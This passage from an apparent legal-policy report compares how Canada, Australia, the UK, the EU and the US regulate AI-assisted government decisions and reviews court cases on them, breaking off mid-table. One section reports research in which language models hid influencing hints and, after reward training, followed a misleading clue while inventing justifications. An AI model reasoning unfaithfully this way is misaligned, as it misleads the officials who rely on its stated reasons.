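Canada's rules are broader. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, applies to federal departments. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore could not avoid the directive by having an official sign each decision. The directive also covers systems that follow fixed rules, including simple formulas like Robodebt's.

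Before putting a system into use, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. The questions concern effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the score also depends on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. Level I is for decisions with little or no impact, and level IV is for those with very serious, usually irreversible effects.

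The level determines which safeguards the department needs. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. According to a 2025 guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, levels II, III and IV require peer review, with at least one expert at levels II and III.

Level III begins just above 50%, but a department that reports enough safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its score. A project that scored 55% would then drop to level II, and the department could let the system decide alone. Some deduction is sensible because safeguards reduce risk, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself and has an obvious interest in the lower level. A licensing agency, for example, could plausibly argue for either level, because a builder who loses a licence may be unable to work for months but can reapply.

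Peer review is a partial check on this. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewers may be officials from other governments, academics, people from civil society groups or outside vendors. Some of these vendors may hope to win contracts from the same department. The Secretariat recommends consulting people from affected groups where possible.

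An applicant is entitled to notice that a system will make or assist the decision, an explanation whose detail depends on the level, and information about how to challenge the result. The department must review its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. The Treasury Board and its Secretariat supervise departments' compliance. The directive gives the applicant no separate tribunal, so the applicant uses whatever appeal already exists for that kind of decision.

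### Australian guidance and a planned law

Australia's guidance covers many of the right questions but does not require particular answers. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, agencies "should consider" mechanisms to keep the agency or the relevant decision-maker responsible when AI contributes to a decision. During design, they should consider whether officials will be able to override the system and whether it fits the limits of the official's legal discretion. Once the system is in use, they should consider what the official needs to know about its limitations and what records to keep of the official's reasoning. They should also plan how to review and test later changes.

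The guidance covers AI-assisted decisions, including cases where AI only analyses data. But an agency could follow it by considering all of its points, even if it then rejected most of them. The Australian government's wider AI policy is firmer. Version 2.0, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name accountable owners for certain AI uses, though neither document gives applicants a right to demand anything.

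The planned law is a response to Robodebt. The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automated decision-making, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit these systems. The government consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. The consultation covered technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them, so the eventual law could apply to AI-assisted decisions.

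From December 10, 2026, a narrower legal duty will require organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make using personal information. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The Australian Information Commissioner enforces it. A builder who is refused a licence will be able to learn from the policy that the licensing agency uses such a program, but not why the agency refused the licence.

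### Article 22C in the United Kingdom

Applicants in the UK have stronger rights, but only against decisions in which no person was meaningfully involved. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, took effect on February 5, 2026. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it applies to significant decisions made solely by automated processing and based at least partly on personal data. The agency must have safeguards that let the person receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article applies whether the system uses machine learning or a fixed formula.

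This replaced an earlier article that generally prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. UK agencies can now automate more freely if the safeguards are in place, although stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Anyone affected can go to court or complain to the data protection regulator, which can investigate and impose penalties.

None of the four safeguards applies if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the AI system largely determined the outcome. The public authority remains legally responsible, as Huq notes, but the applicant loses these safeguards. Suppose two builders are refused licences on the same mistaken recommendation. The first refusal is sent automatically, and the builder can demand human intervention. An official spends 19 minutes on the second and agrees with the system, which leaves the builder with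 none of the safeguards in Article 22C.

The distinction has a sensible basis, because a person has already considered the second builder's case. But the official may have repeated the machine's mistake, and the builder cannot easily find out how long the official spent on the file, because the evidence is in the agency's logs. An agency that claims meaningful involvement should therefore have to produce figures for review times and overrides. Huq argues that officials' existing common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries could fill part of the gap.

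### The GDPR and the AI Act in the European Union

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A public agency will usually need the last exception, and the law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards. German administrative law, for example, allows a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement.

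Article 22 can sometimes apply even though a person makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a credit score from a German scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score a vendor supplies to a regulator whose officials nearly always follow it. It is less clear how the reasoning would apply to a score the agency calculates itself, or to one that officials often reject.

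National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and people can also sue and claim compensation. But each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. The GDPR also protects only people, so a sole trader refused a building licence may have rights under Article 22, while a construction company does not. This limits its usefulness in regulation, where many applicants are companies.

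The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, covers AI-assisted decisions more directly. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and most of those relevant to government are on a list of sensitive uses. A public body that deploys one has to do the following:

- Assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
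- Register its use of the system in an EU database.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them.

The company that provides the system must also design it so that overseers can interpret or ignore its output and stop the system. The Act is one of the few laws that specifically mention automation bias. Six months of logs is too little for a licensing agency, because an error that began in January might not come to light until the following year. The agency should keep its logs for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decisions.

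Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, so it covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. People can also complain to the national authorities that enforce the Act. As with the GDPR, each country decides how far those authorities can fine public bodies.

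Many regulatory decisions may fall outside the list, which includes eligibility for essential public benefits, several uses in policing and migration, and safety components of critical infrastructure. One category's heading mentions access to self-employment, which a builder's licence affects, but the uses described under it concern recruiting and managing workers. The preamble also states that systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement. Even a listed system can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task that does not materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people.

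The EU's AI Act also mostly excludes fixed formulas, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems based only on rules that people wrote. A scheme like Robodebt in the EU would raise questions under the GDPR but probably not under the AI Act.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will be of little practical use before the duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by the relevant date have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. An agency that deploys a system in November 2027 could therefore have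 nearly three more years to comply than an agency that deploys one in January 2028.

### When can an applicant enforce an agency's own rules?

A builder in Europe can complain to a regulator or go to court over a breach of data protection law. The US memorandum, the Canadian directive and the Australian guidance are instructions from one part of government to another. OMB says in a footnote that its memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If a US agency never tested its system, OMB can complain and the chief AI officer can order the agency to stop using it, but an applicant probably cannot sue for breach of the memorandum itself.

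US courts sometimes hold agencies to their own procedures under the *Accardi* principle, named after a 1954 Supreme Court case about Joseph Accardi, whom the government wanted to deport. Regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgement in deciding whether to suspend his deportation. Accardi alleged that the board had not really decided for itself, because the attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted deported that included Accardi. The court held that the attorney general could not bypass his own regulations while they were in force, and that Accardi should have a chance to prove his claim. He failed to prove it and lost in a second Supreme Court case the next year.

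The allegation resembles a complaint that a reviewing official merely signed what an AI system recommended. If a regulation requires an official to exercise judgement, an applicant could argue that no official had done so.

But the principle applies unevenly to less formal rules. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told Ann Hansen that she was not eligible for a benefit. He also failed to recommend a written application, which the agency's claims manual instructed staff to do in such cases. Hansen lost some of the payments she would have received if she had applied that day. The Supreme Court refused to award them, partly because the manual had no legal force. Yet in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Court had criticised another agency for ignoring a publication requirement in its internal manual, because the rights of individuals were affected.

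The kind of harm also matters. In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the court allowed an agency to relax rules meant mainly to help it conduct its business, unless doing so substantially prejudiced the person complaining. A builder would therefore have a much better case over a missed hearing than over a quality report that was a month late, even though the late report might have affected far more people.

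Suppose the licensing agency is a US federal body and promises that an official will hear every builder before a refusal. If the promise is in a binding regulation, a builder refused without a hearing would have a strong *Accardi* claim. If it is in a staff manual, the builder's chances depend on whether the court thinks the agency meant to bind itself and whether the lack of a hearing caused real harm. OMB's memorandum is an even weaker basis for a claim, since OMB wrote it for agencies and expressly said that it creates no rights for the public.

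This gives agencies a reason to keep their promises vague or informal. One solution is to put the few procedures that protect individual applicants, such as notice and a hearing, into regulations. Testing schedules and sample sizes can stay in internal rules, which staff can change without months of public consultation, as long as someone other than the system owner checks compliance.

### Have agencies complied?

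For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the US deadline that passed in April 2026. The Department of Labor reported that all its active high-risk uses complied and that it had paused or stopped any that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

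Other agencies had gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory contained no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses. The EPA's only deployed high-impact use, the model that ranks hazardous waste sites, had not met all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions.

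Several agencies changed how they classified a system. The EPA decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two systems at one of its laboratories. These may have been sensible corrections, since one of the Energy systems was Microsoft's general office assistant. But once a system is no longer classified as high-impact, none of the minimum duties apply to it.

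By contrast, agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in effect, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a search tool that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact. Karanicolas had suggested in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* that the Trump administration might be more inclined to waive inconvenient requirements. So far, agencies have had the easier option of deciding that a system is not high-impact, which requires at most a written explanation. A waiver requires a specific risk assessment, a report to OMB and annual renewal. Karanicolas also argued that risk assessment depends on agencies acting in good faith, and this therefore applies even more strongly to classification.

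Auditors have also found that the inventories are incomplete. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on small business programmes. Officials could not explain the delay, citing missing documents and staff turnover. The agency had paused nearly all its AI use in March 2025 while it revised its policies, so little current use probably went unlisted. But for several years outsiders had no official list of the agency's AI uses.

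The IRS has the opposite problem, a large inventory that its staff did not keep up to date. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate audit with the same main title, examined the 126 active uses that the IRS recorded in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the agency would benefit. At least 43 uses began before the IRS first published an inventory in August 2022, but the agency did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. It took more than two and a half years to list a tool for identifying possible insider threats. Several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases were missing.

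In December 2024, the IRS's public inventory listed fewer than half of the AI uses in its internal inventory (49 of 107). Agencies can lawfully withhold sensitive uses and some research, and a tax authority has good reason not to explain exactly how it detects fraud.

Some of these failings predate the current rules. In an audit published in 2023, GAO found that only 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. FedScoop reported that five of the 20 agencies that had submitted inventories gave comprehensive information about every use. Agencies have also had plenty of time to prepare for the current rules, because the Biden administration introduced similar ones in March 2024.

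Complete paperwork is also limited evidence of good supervision. GAO found in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but the entries give little information about how well its immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). An auditor can easily check whether an agency has filled in the monitoring field, but would need error rates, override rates and a sample of cases to find out whether the monitoring works. OMB could require agencies to report those rates for high-impact systems, except where publication would help people evade the law.

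### Duties, rights and enforcers

| Instrument | Main duties | Are AI-assisted decisions covered? | What an affected person may demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | Yes, if the output is a principal basis | Agencies must offer human review and appeal when appropriate, but people cannot sue under the memorandum | OMB and chief AI officers |
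| Canadian directive | Publish an impact assessment; apply safeguards for its level | Yes | Notice, explanation and details of existing appeals | Treasury Board and its Secretariat |
| Australian accountability guidance | Consider how to keep officials responsible | Yes | Nothing specific | Mainly the agency itself |
| Australian Privacy Act, from December 10, 2026 | Disclose relevant programs in the privacy policy | Yes, if the program's role is substantial and direct | Access to the published policy | Information Commissioner |
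| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Provide safeguards for significant automated decisions | No, if a person is meaningfully involved | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Data protection regulator and courts |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Avoid solely automated decisions unless an exception applies | Sometimes, after *SCHUFA* | Not to be subject to such a decision, or safeguards if an exception applies | Data protection authorities and courts |
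| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses from December 2, 2027 | Assess effects on rights, oversee, register, monitor and keep logs | Yes | Notice and an explanation | National market surveillance authorities |

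## On what grounds can a court overturn a decision that AI made or shaped?

A builder in the United States probably cannot sue an agency for ignoring OMB's memorandum, but can still use the general law on official decisions to ask a court to set aside a licence refusal. Most of the tests in that law predate AI, and the builder can often win without proving that the refusal was wrong. A court that rules against the agency usually cancels the decision or sends it back, so the agency may refuse the builder again for better reasons. Claims for damages are separate and face their own obstacles.

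Five grounds matter most when an agency has used AI. Countries name and combine them differently.

| Ground | What the court asks | Example at the licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful decision-maker | Did the person or body with the legal power actually decide? | Refusals go out before any official has seen them |
| Improper or ignored factors | Did the agency weigh what the law allows and requires? | The system marks down builders with foreign surnames |
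| False reasons | Are the stated reasons the real ones? | The letter cites missing insurance, but a secret risk score caused the refusal |
| Failure to inquire | Did the agency take reasonable steps to inform itself? | Nobody tested the system on demolition licences |
| Unfair procedure | Could the builder learn the case against them and answer it? | The letter gives a score and no explanation |

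### Nobody with the power to decide did so

When a statute gives a power to a particular official or body, nobody else may exercise it without legal authority. Officials can take advice, and senior officials usually act through their staff. But if a computer produced the result and no official thought about it, it is unclear whether anyone made a decision.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter reflected a legal decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax official entered details into a program that produced standard letters, and the letter went out without the official reading it. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept about A$839,000, including interest, if Pintarich paid by a certain date. He paid, and the office then told him that the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.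 Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their own mind and express it, and no official had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the rest of the interest.

The rule that a person must make the decision therefore hurt Pintarich, who had relied on the letter. It could help a builder who was refused a licence without any official considering the application, although the builder would still have no licence. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that automated systems were making it normal for decisions to involve no human thought, and that an agency should not be able to disown something it had sent out as a decision. His view seems fairer, since the tax office chose the program and Pintarich could not have known that nobody there had read the letter. Legislatures can settle the point in advance, as Australia's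 Migration Act does by treating certain decisions by a computer program as the minister's own.

In May 2026, a US court set aside more than 1,400 humanities grant terminations, partly because the people who chose them had no lawful authority to do so. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, explains that Congress gave the power to make these grants to the endowment's chair, who acts with the advice of a council of experts. But two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to end. When the acting chair, Michael McDonald, asked them to spare some, they refused. He had already conceded in an email that "it's your decision". DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with his signature typed on them.

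Judge McMahon concluded that DOGE had no statutory authority to end the grants. On this ground, the terminations would have been unlawful even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and had not used ChatGPT. A regulator could face the same problem if an outside technology team controlled its AI system and its own officials could not overrule the results. The officials' signatures on the refusals would not prove that they had made the decisions.

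### Factors the agency may not consider

US courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", under the Administrative Procedure Act. The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), about a regulator that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency fails the test if it does any of the following:

- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
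- It entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem.
- It gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it.
- It reaches a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The Constitution bars agencies from relying on some factors even when a statute would allow them. McMahon held that the humanities terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She did not rule on whether the terminations were arbitrary and capricious. Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had suggested that some Administrative Procedure Act claims over grant money belong in a different court, and winning on that ground would have added nothing to the remedy. The ruling is therefore a precedent on constitutional rights and legal authority. It does not decide how the arbitrary-and-capricious test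 applies to AI, although the facts would have given the challengers plenty of support for that claim.

The court found that the government had used ChatGPT, and the government did not dispute it. Fox gave ChatGPT only short descriptions of the grants when he asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. He did not define the term, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the writings offered insight into Jewish thought. ChatGPT did not select all the grants. Fox and Cavanaugh also used keyword searches, for terms such as "melting pot" and "equality", and ratings by the endowment's staff.

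The government argued that if the grants had been sorted by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it. McMahon rejected that argument, finding "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", according to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully checked whether the answers made sense. Accepting the government's argument would have created what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink". McMahon permanently barred the government from giving the terminations any effect, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

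The challengers had unusually good evidence because the criterion was written in the prompt. A licensing agency is unlikely to instruct its system to refuse builders with foreign surnames. If the system has learned to do so from past decisions, its instructions will still look lawful.

### Sources that do not exist

A court can also reject an agency's reasons because the evidence for them is missing. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found this defect, among many others, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), an August 19 ruling on grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. In June, the department had invited applications under new conditions, which required applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy" (roughly, an understanding of how a healthy body works). Three days later, it ended nearly all the existing grants.

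The department's notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. According to the challengers' declaration, nobody could find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. The judge, Christopher Cooper, called references like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at the department had used AI, and his legal conclusion did not depend on whether anyone had.

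Cooper would probably have reached the same result if the references had been genuine. He found the policy likely to be arbitrary and capricious, partly because its key terms were too vague to follow and the department had not acknowledged how much it was changing the programme. The department had also admitted a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, while Congress had reserved most of the money for programmes already proven to work. Cooper made this preliminary ruling before seeing the full administrative record. The ruling stops the department from applying the new conditions while the case continues, but does not restore the grants the department had ended.

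An invented quotation mattered more in *Horvath v. Canada*, which the Federal Court of Canada decided on November 3, 2026. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes the case. A tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status after learning that a Hungarian court had convicted him of harassing his former partner. He said that he had not known about the conviction and that the police force he once worked for had invented the charges. The tribunal had to decide whether harassment was a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. It quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that harassment was serious.

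The judge, Angus Grant, found no such statement in the court's rulings. He wrote that he would have overlooked a missing citation to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase without a citation. But this quotation appeared to settle the main question the tribunal had to answer. He found other errors and sent the case back to the tribunal.

Grant called the origin of the quotation "completely unclear" and did not find that AI produced it. Nobody raised AI during the case. The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that the tribunal used AI and thinks someone carelessly misread the large volume of case law the government supplied. The board that runs the tribunal tells its members not to use AI when writing decisions.

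Neither case required the challengers to prove where the false references came from. This helps a builder, who can check whether a regulation cited in a refusal exists but cannot access the agency's computers. The invented source still has to matter to the decision, however. If the agency refused a licence because the builder's insurance had expired, and the letter also cited a nonexistent guidance note on keeping paperwork tidy, a court would probably uphold the refusal.

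### Stated reasons and real reasons

A US court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and will not accept better ones its lawyers think of later. In the teenage pregnancy case, the government's lawyers told Cooper that not every programme had to cover abstinence or body literacy. He rejected this argument because the department's notices had made both compulsory.

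The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court concluded this explanation was contrived and sent the matter back. Courts seldom go that far. They normally presume officials acted properly, and since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) they have been reluctant to question them about how they reached a decision.

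A court needs documents that show the real reason for a decision to discover that the stated reason is false. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents as its administrative record. None explained how anyone had chosen which grants to terminate or mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more. The termination letters had told recipients that their grants failed to comply with their terms, but the evidence contained no such findings about individual recipients. McMahon used the *Department of Commerce* principle to explain why she needed the fuller record, though her final ruling rested on the other grounds.

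AI makes it easy to produce convincing reasons that played no part in the decision. If a licensing system refuses a builder's application and then writes three paragraphs about insurance, insurance may not be why it refused.

### What a model's explanation can show

A language model generates its explanations as it does the rest of its text, by predicting likely words, which does not guarantee an accurate report of the calculations behind its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. They found that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as schools teach.

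Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the problem on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

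Another part of the study trained a model in settings where a clue pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the clue more than 99% of the time. In most of these settings, it mentioned this in less than 2% of cases, and it often made up an argument for why the wrong answer was right. A licensing system might similarly refuse an application because of a previous official's note in the file, then justify the refusal on other grounds.

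These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may disclose more of what influenced their answers. Written reasoning is also more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that models' written reasoning usually showed that they had used a clue when the clue was too complicated to use without writing out the steps. So a step-by-step calculation of whether an insurance policy covered certain dates deserves more trust than a paragraph on why a builder seems unreliable, especially if the system wrote that paragraph after deciding.

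How much this matters in court depends on whether the official read the file before signing. If an official reads the file, concludes that the builder's insurance has expired, and signs a letter that the system drafted, the reasons are the official's own, just as they would be if a junior colleague had drafted the letter. If the official signs without reading the file, the system's text is the only explanation the agency has, and these experiments give good reason to doubt it. Lee reported in August 2026 that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn agency actions that involved AI, partly because usually nobody can tell how such a system reached its conclusion.

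### Should courts be stricter with AI than with officials?

Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, thinks courts should be able to overturn agency decisions shaped by AI. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, Salem notes that agencies may not rely on improper factors, but an agency cannot know exactly which factors influenced a model's output. He argues that if an improper factor influenced the output and the agency relied on that output, the agency has relied on the improper factor too. Salem thinks the danger is greater with models that agencies buy. Vendors train them partly on social media, which contains racist remarks and much else that no official could lawfully consider, and licence terms often prevent the agency from inspecting the data.

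Salem's example is a model that Amazon built to choose among job applicants. It learned from CVs that came mostly from men, and it marked down any CV that contained the word "women's". The engineers tried to remove the bias but abandoned the project because they could not be sure that no other bias remained.

Courts cannot directly observe an official's reasoning either. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but costs may influence its officials anyway, perhaps without their realising it. Courts deal with this by checking the agency's procedures and stated reasons. Salem argues that courts tolerate the remaining uncertainty because agencies have to use people, whereas they can avoid using AI. Unlike a model, officials also swear an oath, have legal protection if they speak candidly or report wrongdoing, and work under freedom of information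 laws.

The best reply is that an agency can test a model in ways it could never test an official. It can run the same application a thousand times with different surnames and see whether the result changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where language models screened job candidates whose names suggested different races or sexes. Once the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. This bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. The result supports Salem's distrust of explanations, but also shows that outsiders can detect an improper factor without seeing inside the model or its training data.

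Salem's argument about training data also goes too far. An official who has read racist remarks online does not rely on them in every later decision, and a model trained on such remarks does not necessarily do so either. The remarks matter only if they affected the result. The safeguards for officials still apply, because officials still choose the system, write its instructions and sign its decisions. In the humanities case, the spreadsheets of questions and answers showed the court part of the selection process more exactly than most officials' memories would have.

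But tests like these reveal only the factors that someone thinks to vary, and an agency has to run them and keep the results. Salem's case for strictness is therefore strong against an agency that never examined the model it bought, but much weaker against one that can show a judge what happened when it changed the surname on 1,000 applications.

### The duty to find out

English law already has a rule about decision-makers who know too little, and Huq wants courts to apply it to AI-assisted decisions. The rule comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it little time to choose pupils for them. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the decision unreasonable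 and ordered the council to go ahead with the original plan.

The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock asked whether he had put the right question to himself and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

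Later cases made the duty less demanding than it may sound. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the public authority to decide what inquiries to make. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that having the relevant information matters more when the authority has wider discretion.

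Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing standard is strict enough, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the standard can stay as it is, because an authority that relies heavily on a system needs information about that system to make a rational decision.

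A builder who is refused a demolition licence has a good argument under Huq's approach if the licensing agency never tested its system on such licences. The argument is stronger still if a quality report showed a 40% error rate and the official never looked at it. If the agency instead tested 20 demolition cases and found no errors, it should have tested more, because a system with a 10% error rate would pass such a test about 12% of the time. But a court might still hold that a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with that test, which is a reason to take Craig's doubts seriously.

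Courts have already required one public body to investigate its software, under a different duty. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police force's use of facial recognition cameras in public places. Equality law required the force to consider the possible effects on different groups. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but held that the force had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, but the court held that this did not excuse the force.

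That part of the ruling matters to any agency that buys its AI system. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, makes a similar point about the *Tameside* duty, warning that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where important inputs came from or how good they are. An agency that might have to defend its decisions in court should insist on being able to test the system before it signs the contract.

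### A fair chance to answer

A decision based on good evidence can still be unlawful if the person affected had no fair chance to respond. In the United States, the Constitution guarantees due process before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a licence or benefit they already hold. A first-time applicant may have a weaker claim. In Britain, agencies have a general duty to act fairly, and rights such as those in Article 22C of the UK GDPR add to it.

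US courts decide how much process is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): how much the person stands to lose; how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help; and what that safeguard would cost the government. George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had been stopped, argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, because it thought such decisions depended mostly on written medical reports and an earlier hearing would add little.

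Judges could weigh these factors with a rough calculation, although they rarely put numbers on them. Suppose the licensing agency proposes not to renew 5,000 licences and is wrong about 400 of them. An hour's conversation with each builder would take 5,000 hours and might expose half the mistakes. The agency would then spend 25 hours of officials' time for each builder who kept a licence as a result. That time would be easy to justify if the builder would otherwise go months without work, but harder to justify if the only issue were the expiry date on a certificate, which the builder could dispute by email.

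A person also needs to know what to dispute. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive, which nurses had previously decided. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Salem mentions an amputee who lost hours because the system recorded no "foot problems". The amputee could easily have corrected this, but only after learning that the answer about feet had affected the result.

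State courts stopped the algorithm without applying the *Mathews* factors. In 2018, a judge barred the state from using it until officials properly adopted the rule, because they had not given the public adequate notice that an algorithm would replace nurses' discretion. Recipients raised due process in separate federal litigation, where they argued that the letters did not adequately explain why their hours had fallen. It was clear in both cases that the state had used the algorithm, so the courts did not have to determine what had produced the decisions.

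Trade secrets can prevent people from contesting a decision even when they know that a computer produced it. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In 2017, a federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

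## Why do internal supervision and legal challenge need different policies?

An agency that writes a single policy for internal supervision and legal challenge will probably do one of them badly. A lawsuit can protect people from a system without measuring how well it works. The Houston teachers, for example, stopped their district from dismissing them over scores they could not verify, and the court never had to work out how many of the scores were wrong. Internal supervision measures how well the system works, but it may do nothing for a particular teacher who wants to keep a job.

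### How the two routes differ

| | Internal supervision | Legal challenge |
|---|---|---|
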